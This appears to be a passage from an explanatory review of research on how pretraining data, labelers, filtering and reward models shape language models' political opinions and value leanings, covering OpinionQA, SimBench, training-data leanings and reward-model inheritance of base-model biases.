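| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
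| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models' opinions came closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. Text-davinci-003 came closest to liberals and people on high incomes, and OpenAI's tuned models also matched well-educated people better than others. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the labelers OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. OpenAI hasn't published who labeled the data for its commercial models, so the resemblance is at best weak evidence that labelers shaped the models' opinions.

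Text-davinci-003 shifted toward liberals only relative to other groups. Its match with liberals fell to 0.721, from 0.774 for davinci, but its match with everyone else fell further.

Most of the overall drop seems to come from the model's confidence. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and no large group is that united. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. When the researchers exaggerated each group's majority view in the same way, the model matched liberals and moderates well. Post-training had therefore changed both which answers the model favored and how strongly it favored them, and the score combines the two effects.

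Training on human feedback does not always change which groups a model matches best. AI21's tuned model matched moderates best, as the company's base models did. But its score with conservatives was 0.780, down from 0.800 for the similarly named base model, while its score with liberals barely changed.

Every model poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI's earlier paper reported almost no labelers over 65, but this doesn't fully explain the poor match with that age group, because the base models, which were trained without labelers, also matched older people badly.

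### The flat-answer objection

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue that these scores reflect the groups more than the models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance.

All the models favored whichever answer was labeled "A", especially the smaller models. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women. To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with the answers in many orders and averaged the results. For example, a model that picks "A" 70% of the time regardless of what it stands for will average 50% yes and 50% no over both orders of a yes/no question.

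After this correction, the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly across the options, whatever the question. Real people split about evenly on whether they are male or female, but nearly all say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models split about evenly on both questions. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

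These questions ask about personal facts, and a model has no sex or income to report, so they may not be a fair test of its opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pew's opinion polls and again found that models scored highest with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. OpenAI's and AI21's base models had best matched moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, and these groups have the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories. People over 65 and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers within theirs. The objection therefore explains both the groups that base models seemed to represent and two of the groups they seemed to neglect.

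More recent figures show how misleading this can be. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, report how far a flat answer is from several groups' answers to 59 Pew questions about economic issues. All the questions have four options, so the distances convert directly into OpinionQA scores:

| Group | OpinionQA score of a flat answer |
|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.834 |
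| Republican | 0.832 |
| All respondents | 0.818 |
| Democrat | 0.763 |
| Very liberal | 0.744 |

On these questions, a model with no opinions would look distinctly conservative. Its score with the whole public would also be about the same as ada's score with moderates on the full set of polls. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but a score of 0.82 is clearly weak evidence by itself.

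Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answer options shuffled and report that their results held. This doesn't answer the objection, because a model that gives every option about the same probability will do so in any order.

The objection is weaker against the shift after post-training, since text-davinci-003's answers were far from uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that a preference for options in certain positions could also have produced that shift. However, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) still found a lean after changing the order of the options. It used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, and most of the larger post-trained models landed on the libertarian left. In this setup, a model that responds only to the format ends up near the center, so a central position may just mean that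 the test detected no clear view.

### Scores that start from a flat answer

One solution is to give a flat answer a score of zero. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, did this for 45 models, using 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries. They measured the gap between two sets of answers by total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The basic score is

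$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(\text{people}, \text{model})}{\text{TVD}(\text{people}, \text{flat answer})}\right)$$

A score of 100 is a perfect match, and a negative score means the model did worse than a flat answer.

The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90, so base models contain some information about how people answer, but their predictions are not much better than a flat answer. The best model overall was the post-trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, including the small post-trained model OLMo-2-7B-Instruct at −21.36, because confident wrong predictions score lower than a flat answer.

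Hu and colleagues used the method that suited each kind of model better. They read the base models' probabilities for each option and asked the post-trained models to write out percentages. This is a fair way to compare the models' best predictions, but it doesn't show which kind gives more representative answers when people simply ask a question.

Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training's tendency to concentrate probability on one answer. They estimate that this loss of variety lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, while other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46 points.

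Flat answers could also produce much of this pattern. To keep the score stable, Hu and colleagues divided by the average distance for the whole dataset rather than the distance for each question. Suppose that average is 0.25. A flat answer then scores 80 on a question where the public is 0.05 away from an even split, and −80 where the public is 0.45 away. Flat answers average zero overall but score highly where the public is closely divided. A base model's advantage on divisive questions is therefore weak evidence that it understands the disagreement.

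*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training base models on real survey results brought their answers closer to those of OpinionQA's groups, even in polls on topics left out of the training. The models may already have had relevant knowledge that the usual prompts failed to bring out. But they could also have learned some general habits of survey respondents, so the result is only partial evidence of such knowledge.

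### Imitating people and estimating their answers

Researchers can get public opinion out of a model in two ways, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation and estimation. In emulation, researchers have the model answer many times as a member of the public and count the answers. In estimation, they ask it directly what percentage of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that confusing the two explains many of the conflicting results in this field.

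They tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on the 59 economic questions, first for the whole public and then for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. To have the base models emulate a group, they gave them the start of an interview in which a participant might say "I am a Democrat" before hearing the survey question. They told the post-trained models to answer as a member of the group. The models answered 100 times in their own words and weren't shown the options, so they couldn't favor an option because it was labeled "A". Another AI model then matched each answer to an option.

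The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better and a flat answer gets 0.582.

| Models | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than a flat answer, mainly because they kept writing nearly the same thing. Their answers shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers had increased the randomness.

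The base models beat a flat answer in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for being near the right option, but in only 11 of 21 by TVD, which doesn't. They tended to favor the right side of the scale but get the percentages wrong. By TVD, all three base models beat a flat answer for Democrats and very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. This is partly because conservatives' answers to these questions were closer to flat, which left less room for improvement.

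The differences between groups are better evidence against the flat-answer objection. If a base model gave only flat answers, its Democrats and Republicans would sound alike. But groups that were far apart in real life also tended to be far apart in the base models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, though the gaps were about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models matched this pattern less closely (0.35 to 0.59) and exaggerated the gaps to about twice their real size.

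The post-trained versions of the two larger models were clearly better at estimation, while the small models showed little difference. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best at 0.267. Post-training changes the answers a model gives when asked to speak for itself or for someone else, but it evidently doesn't erase its ability to estimate public opinion. A developer who only wants to know what the public thinks may therefore do better asking the post-trained model for percentages than using the base model.

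The evidence for base models as imitators is fairly narrow. The questions cover one subject, and Pew asked them in 2019, while the models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025. The prompts also differed. For the whole public, the post-trained models had to "reflect the full range of American opinion" without seeing their other answers, which is hard to do one answer at a time. About 13% to 21% of the base models' responses were unusable and had to be discarded.

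### The collapse of default opinions

A narrow range of answers is less of a problem if users can easily get the model to take another point of view. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they can. It distinguishes a model's default, or the side it takes when nobody specifies one, from its steerability, or how well it follows an instruction to take a given side.

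The main experiments used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. Models were trained to favor one side and tested on new questions, including some about work and family, which had been left out of training.

After SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on nearly every new question. The share of questions on which it could follow instructions to take either side fell from 88% to 0.9%. Its ability to recognize which answer fitted which value also fell, from 76% to 11%. It seems to have failed to give the other side's answer more because it could no longer identify that answer than because it refused to give it.

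This damage was partly reversible and partly a product of the multiple-choice format. Extra training on recognizing the two sides brought steerability back to 95%, while the model still took the trained side by default 90% of the time. When the model wrote answers in its own words, it could still argue for the side it had been trained against. Its average agreement with the requested view fell only from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement.

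Disagreement among labelers did little to keep models from adopting the majority's side. In the RLHF runs with the weakest KL penalty, models took the trained side by default on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous and on 93% when a quarter of them favored the other side. Dierking and colleagues picked that quarter at random, so the reward model averaged out the dissent like label noise. With a 55/45 split, models took the trained side on 70% of questions, still well above the majority's 55% share of the labels.

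They also ran a smaller test with Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities. Before any of their training, the model gave the liberal side's answer on 82% of 374 political questions. On religious questions, where the groups were atheists and Protestants, it split 52% to 48%. After one-sided SFT, it gave the trained side's answer on 93% of political questions, averaged over one run in each direction. Since neither run can exceed 100%, the run trained toward the conservative side must have reached at least 86%. Steerability fell less than in the earlier test, from 46% to 31%, but it had started much lower.

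Dierking and colleagues conclude that "the base model does not start neutral". This can be consistent with the finding that base models give flat answers, because the 82% counts which answer got the higher probability, even if the split was 51% to 49%. A model can therefore be nearly flat on each question and still lean the same way on most of them.

It is less certain that the lean came from pretraining. "Base" in this paper means the model before the experiment's own training. One of the three models, GPT-4.1 mini, had certainly been through post-training, and the paper doesn't specify which version of Llama-3.1 it used. A raw base model would be unlikely to follow instructions on 88% of the everyday questions, so earlier labelers may already have shaped the model that did. A lean could also come from the training documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training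 Data?* (2025) measured the politics of such documents directly.

Polls may also understate how cautious post-training makes a model. Developers encourage tuned models to avoid taking a stance on contentious issues, but Santurkar and colleagues found that these models seldom chose the option to refuse in a multiple-choice poll, in some cases only 1–2% of the time. A model that takes a side in a poll might still decline to take one in conversation, as ChatGPT often did in the WildChat data.

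### Matching the public and being right

A model can match the public perfectly and still be wrong. If 30% of people believe a false claim, a model that always rejects it would score 0.70 on OpinionQA's metric, while one that endorses it 30% of the time would score a perfect 1. Some of SimBench's datasets also ask about facts, and the target is the share of people who chose each answer, including the wrong ones.

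Even the best models also did very badly on SimBench's questions about conspiracy theories, often worse than predicting that every answer was equally popular. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training stops models from reproducing such beliefs. That is a problem for a pollster, but presumably what someone asking whether a conspiracy is real would prefer. Asking models to estimate how many people hold a belief avoids this conflict, because a model can report that 30% of people believe something without endorsing it.

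Matching the public isn't clearly the right aim on questions of value either. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe, not a benchmark for developers to optimize, because a model that matched people exactly would also reproduce their prejudices. No model could match everyone anyway, since moving closer to Democrats on guns or abortion means moving away from Republicans.

A developer could also choose a public other than the American one. OpinionQA covers only Americans, whereas the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand together supply only 27.9% of SimBench's data. SimBench's questions are all in English, though, so it doesn't test whether a model's views change with the language. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) dropped the left–right scale and asked models to react to 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling parties and their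 opponents in 23 countries. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, a pattern that a score based on American Democrats and Republicans would miss.

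## Who wrote the training text and which way it leans

A poll measures a model's opinions after training, so it can't show which stage of training they came from. Where developers have published the training text, examining it can help. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training data of three open models. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents at every stage, with the widest gap in post-training.

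### Counting political documents

The researchers randomly sampled English documents from the training data for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on its vocabulary, its positions and the points of view it omitted. "Neutral" included text with no political content.

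| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

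Left- and right-leaning documents together made up an average of 5.4% of the pretraining samples and 2.5% of the post-training samples. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the main pretraining mix holds roughly 3.2 billion documents outside code and mathematics. If 2.17% of these lean right, that is about 70 million documents, so the base model has had plenty of conservative writing to learn from.

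Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the text with the models' own. For each of eight policy issues, another language model marked documents as supporting or opposing a position, and the data's score was

$$\frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. Stricter law and order had 705 documents in support and 919 opposed, for a score of −0.13.

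The models then responded to 239 statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times each, with varied wordings and prompts. Across the eight issues, their scores correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, but more weakly.

### Two sources that lean the same way

If both stages lean left, deferring to the base model can reduce the lean but can't cancel it. Suppose, for illustration, that each source passes on the balance of its political documents. The base model would then take the left-leaning side 64% of the time, as in Dolma 3, and labelers would prefer that side 82% of the time, as in the DPO data. Even a developer who ignored the labelers completely would end up at 64%.

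Under the KL formula, RLHF could produce a model that leans further than either source. With $\beta = 1$, these two leans combine to 89%. The result drops below the labelers' 82% only when $\beta$ exceeds about 1.6, far above the 0.1 used in the DPO experiments, and it is still about 70% with $\beta = 5$.

The example probably overstates how much the DPO data shifts the model, because the chosen and rejected answers may both lean left. In the datasets Bhatia and colleagues examined, the two answers usually took the same stance. The SFT ratio of 6.28 is more worrying because the model imitates the SFT answers directly.

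### How far to trust the count

The classifier made more mistakes with left-leaning text. On news articles that people had rated, it recognized 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On documents from the training data, the figures were 81% and 89%. If missed documents were the only problem, correcting for them using the news figures would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25. One possible explanation for the extra mistakes is that the classifying models lean left themselves and so label mildly left-leaning text as neutral.

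False alarms are harder to correct for. In the news test, the classifier labeled 14% of neutral articles as left or right. The rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier flagged only 6% of Dolma 3 in total. But neutral documents are so common that a false-alarm rate of 2% would account for nearly a third of everything it flagged. The test on training documents included no neutral ones, so it can't measure this rate.

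To check the classifier's result, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 of the most visited US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matching documents in Dolma 3. This is the same direction the classifier found, but 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning. The check also may not be fully independent of the classifier, because the researchers describe restricting it to documents the classifier had already marked as left or right.

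The correlation of 0.88 between Falcon 2's stances and RefinedWeb's is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on eight issues and the datasets are so similar that almost any of them would fit. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2's stances must correlate with the Pile's at between 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon 2 never saw the Pile. The method therefore can't trace a model's stances to its own training data.

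A correlation also ignores the overall level, so a model could be further left than its data by the same amount on every issue and still have a correlation of 1. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues agree that none of this shows the training text caused the models' leanings, which would require changing the text and seeing whether the model changed too.

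An older paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), has the same limitation. It placed early models in all four quadrants of the Political Compass and suggested that newer models might be more libertarian because they learned from web text instead of older books, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways.

The post-training ratios are also poor evidence about labelers, because models wrote much of the text. One frequent topic in the political SFT documents has keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful", "assistant" and "user". Documents on this topic look like chatbot replies to requests about social groups. If a refusal to stereotype counts as left-leaning, part of the 6.28 ratio reflects the developers' safety rules rather than labelers' choices between two answers. But the topic was also common among right-leaning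 documents, so its effect on the ratio is unclear.

The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents also doesn't show which side is correct. If left-leaning documents are more accurate on one topic and right-leaning documents on another, balancing their numbers would improve a model's answers on one topic or the other, but not both. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal balance, and they point out that giving every opinion equal space would mean including defenses of Nazism.

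### Volume instead of votes

In an opinion poll, each person counts once. In pretraining, people count in proportion to how much text they leave behind. If a share $p$ of people hold a view and publish $a$ pages each, while everyone else publishes $b$ pages each, the view's share of the text is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If 30% of people each write five times as much as each of the others ($p = 30\%$, $a = 10$, $b = 2$), they produce 68% of the text. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. That could arise from equal numbers of left- and right-leaning people if those on the left published 1.77 times as many documents each. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether this happened or whether left-leaning people were the majority.

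Internet text overrepresents people who post often, most of all on forums. A base model can learn a great deal about the views of someone who posts ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, but nothing directly about the views of someone who only reads.

Most open training sets draw mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Small organizations with something to sell or announce wrote many of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The two lowest tiers, mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites, held 70.5% of the pages counted. Examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. The top tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet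 Archive, held 2.7%.

Languages are unevenly represented too. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. Arabic has several times as many speakers as Turkish but about half as many pages.

English may also make up a larger share of the crawl than of the web. OBDILCI's *WWW state of multilingualism* estimates that about 20% of all web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. On the most visited sites, it estimates that Chinese accounts for under 3%. OBDILCI and Common Crawl use different methods, which could explain part of the gap.

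Wikipedia's volunteer editors are also unrepresentative. In the survey cited by Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), 14% of editors worldwide identified as women. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, so their direct effect may be small. But Wikipedia has had a much larger indirect role, because developers have used it as an example of good writing when choosing other pages to train on.

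### How filters choose the text

Developers discard most of the text they collect. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Removing spam, adult sites, very short pages and non-English text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After further selection, about 3.2 billion web documents, or one in eighty of the original, went into the main training mix.

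Removing duplicates makes the text even less like a vote. It leaves roughly one copy of an article that a thousand sites reposted, but keeps all thousand versions of a point that people made in their own words. This reduces the influence of mass copying and also discards evidence of which articles people thought worth repeating.

Developers usually filter the pages for quality next. They train a simple classifier on examples of good text and ordinary text, then use it to score every other page by how closely the page resembles the good examples. The score depends on wording, so a fluent page that repeats a misconception can easily outrank a clumsy page that corrects it.

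The examples of good text used to train a quality filter affect which text it keeps. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, these examples included Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested this kind of filter on articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article highly if it came from a wealthier, urban or larger school, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters using site owners' descriptions of themselves, and found that removal rates varied with topic and region.

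More recent filters rely on chatbots. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational pages, developers had a post-trained Llama model rate sample pages and trained a classifier on its ratings. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Whether a page is classified as educational depends partly on its format. In a stress test that Common Crawl describes, rewriting documents in Wikipedia's style changed the filter's decision on about 7% of them.

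The Olmo 3 team trained its classifier to recognize good text using answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and three collections of chatbot conversations. The classifier then sorted the pages on each topic into twenty quality bands. In one illustration in *Olmo 3*, the developers drop the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

This weakens the contrast between the base model and the labelers. Earlier labelers helped shape the chatbots, and the chatbots' answers now help filter the web pages a new base model learns from. If those labelers liked a tidy, explanatory style, the filter will favor pages written that way, and a base model trained on those pages can't correct that preference.

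The share of training text on each topic doesn't follow public interest either. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixtures of text and chose the mixture they predicted would lead to the best benchmark scores. Science, technology and software made up a much larger share of that mixture than they do of the web.

Filtering doesn't seem to reverse the political lean. The four pretraining datasets were filtered differently but had very similar scores on the eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. The two that Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, RefinedWeb and the Pile, had higher left-to-right ratios than the Olmo 3 data. That might mean filtering reduces the lean, but the datasets also come from different years and sources.

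### How much of the text people still write

Web text is still the largest part of the training data for several recent open models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that it makes up 76.9% of the first-stage mix for Olmo 3, 79.8% for SmolLM3 and 92.6% for Marin. Much of the rest, such as academic papers and code from GitHub, also came from the internet. But people no longer write every page on the internet.

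Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 24% of crawled pages contained text that AI had written or revised, up from almost none before 2022. They ran two AI detectors on 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors wrongly flagged pages from before chatbots were common. The share was 27.5% in the least-linked tier and 11.6% in the most-linked one. It was higher in English than in other languages.

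Their growth rates imply roughly 11% for January 2025, just after Olmo 3's crawls end. The share across all its crawls should be lower because they go back many years. Models trained on newer crawls will learn from considerably more AI text, and so from more of the habits that earlier post-training gave chatbots.

Developers also add such text deliberately. For the Trinity models, a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Rephrasing presumably keeps most of a page's claims but replaces its author's voice. A model trained on the rephrased text may still learn what people believed, but it learns less about how they argued for it or how sure they sounded.

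*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that four of its models trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. To vary the synthetic text, the developers combined randomly chosen prompt features and based some of the text on documents retrieved from a collection of 994 million web pages.

Most of the synthetic text was not verified. The argument given for this is that each document contains many small lessons, and an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" spoils only one of them. This is reasonable if the errors are scattered, like label noise. It works less well for a bias that the generating model repeats across millions of documents, because the correct tokens around each instance don't offset it.

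Human-written text still seems to be necessary for training. In the experiments in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), the best models learned from a mix of real and synthetic documents. The paper describes real internet text as higher in quality and more worth repeating, and synthetic text as an additional source once repetition stops helping.

The web's share falls further in midtraining, a stage near the end of pretraining. Common Crawl supplied 22.5% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix. Much of the rest was practice material for mathematics, code, question answering and following instructions. The whole mix is less than 2% of all the tokens, but developers use it near the end because they expect it to have a large effect on what the model can do.

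Midtraining also makes a base model harder to distinguish from a finished assistant. Before post-training, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on instructions, conversations and records of AI agents at work. After this midtraining it scored 92.1% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, while four rival models scored between 91.4% and 94.3% after post-training. Comparing that checkpoint with the finished assistant would not separate the views of web authors from those of labelers, because the checkpoint has already learned from both.

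## The same preference data on two different base models

A reward model stands in for the labelers. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model, replacing its next-token output with a single score, and training it on preference data. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model learned from its training text.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data to test how much of the base model's influence remained. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. More preference data narrowed the difference, though not in every comparison.

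### Scoring every possible word

The method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, so every token can feasibly be tested. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in turn as the answer, and recorded the reward model's score. This ranks the whole vocabulary without random sampling.

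A small reward model built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest, with words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" close behind. "Hitler" and "murderers" were near the bottom. Across ten public reward models, the rankings broadly agreed with those of internet users who had voted on what they preferred. But reward models trained for much the same purpose could rank words very differently.

The 2026 paper examines whether the starting model explains some of those differences. It sorts words by psychologists' "Big Two" dimensions of human values. **Agency** covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". **Communion** covers relationships, with words such as "love", "support" and "friendship". The researchers took word stems for each from a published dictionary and expanded them by hand into 963 words, 162 of them nouns.

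### Freedom and love

They first compared the same ten public reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. Each model scored the 162 nouns as answers to 54 prompts. The prompts were variations on two questions, with half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst.

The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher, with reported effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43. The models also differed on a second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern. In a reanalysis of the 2025 data, Llama reward models tended to favor words about authority, while Gemma reward models tended to favor words about sanctity.

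This comparison alone is fairly weak evidence that the starting model is responsible. Ten models and 54 prompts make 540 combinations, but the prompts are close paraphrases, so the effective sample is closer to ten. The models' developers also used different preference data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion, so size could matter too.

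### The same difference without a reward model

The researchers then looked for the difference in the language models themselves. Under the KL formula, the reward that would turn one language model into another is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The researchers could therefore compute an implicit reward score by comparing Llama's and Gemma's probabilities for each word, without training a reward model.

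The plain ratio has a flaw. Suppose Llama gives some scrap of computer code a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion. The ratio is 1,000, yet neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted each word by its average probability under the two models:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{Llama}} + p_{\text{Gemma}}}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{Llama}}}{p_{\text{Gemma}}}$$

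If Llama answered "Freedom" 30% of the time and Gemma did so 0.1% of the time (invented figures), the score would be about 0.86. The scrap of code scores almost zero.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" or "obedience", and compared it with the original. Those ten words had the highest scores, and words from the other moral categories scored zero.

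They then compared the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B with post-trained Gemma 2 models of three sizes. In all three comparisons, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token the vocabularies share, and "Love" had the lowest. The split between agency and communion also appeared in the raw pretrained models, and the differences between families seemed to grow with model size, up to 70 billion parameters. This is the paper's best evidence that the difference begins in pretraining, because no labelers had yet influenced those models.

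### Identical labels, different starting points

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and training settings. They later added Qwen2.5 3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table also includes two public reward models that other researchers trained on a much larger mixture of data.

| Starting models | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion |
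|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed early, then persisted |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Shrank with more data, with about 100,000 needed to close most of it |
| Llama and Qwen | about 77,000 (Skywork) | Didn't narrow, and may have widened |
| Llama and Qwen | up to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Still present at the largest size |
| Llama and Gemma (public models) | more than 630,000 | Still large |

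In the first run, the gap was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few snapshots and leveled off about a third of the way through training. The two reward models moved toward each other. Gemma's score for "choice" rose while its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, and Llama's scores for "families" and "marriages" rose while its score for "accuracy" fell. So training on the labels shifted how both models scored these values, but it stopped having much effect before the gap closed.

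The last row of the table is hard to interpret, although it looks like the strongest evidence of persistence. The developers of those public models added a training term to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text. That term may also have preserved the starting model's values.

The other runs could also overstate how much of a base model's starting lean persists. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so training every parameter might have erased more of that lean. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the paper doesn't establish how the amount of data needed grows with model size.

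Another problem is that these runs started from "Instruct" models, which Meta, Google and Alibaba had already post-trained. The runs therefore show that a reward model inherits values from its starting model, including any that earlier labelers put there. Tracing those values to pretraining depends on the separate comparison of probabilities.

The 100,000 figure is large compared with the data used in some of the experiments described earlier. In the Claude test, the human-label reward model that beat ICM's learned from only 5,000 labels. Claude 4 Sonnet is a much larger model, so the figure may not carry over. But with so few labels, some of what looked like the labelers' judgment may have come from the starting model.

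### Similar results on other traits

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* cites a parallel result on politeness from *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models short scenarios, such as one in which someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. Each scenario states the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks what the expert would say from options such as "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight the model puts on being informative, being kind, and appearing to be a certain sort of speaker.

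Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Both models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, which consists of AI judgments and rewards truthfulness, than after training on HH-RLHF. But Qwen put more weight on it than Llama did on either dataset, and the two models' overall profiles didn't converge.

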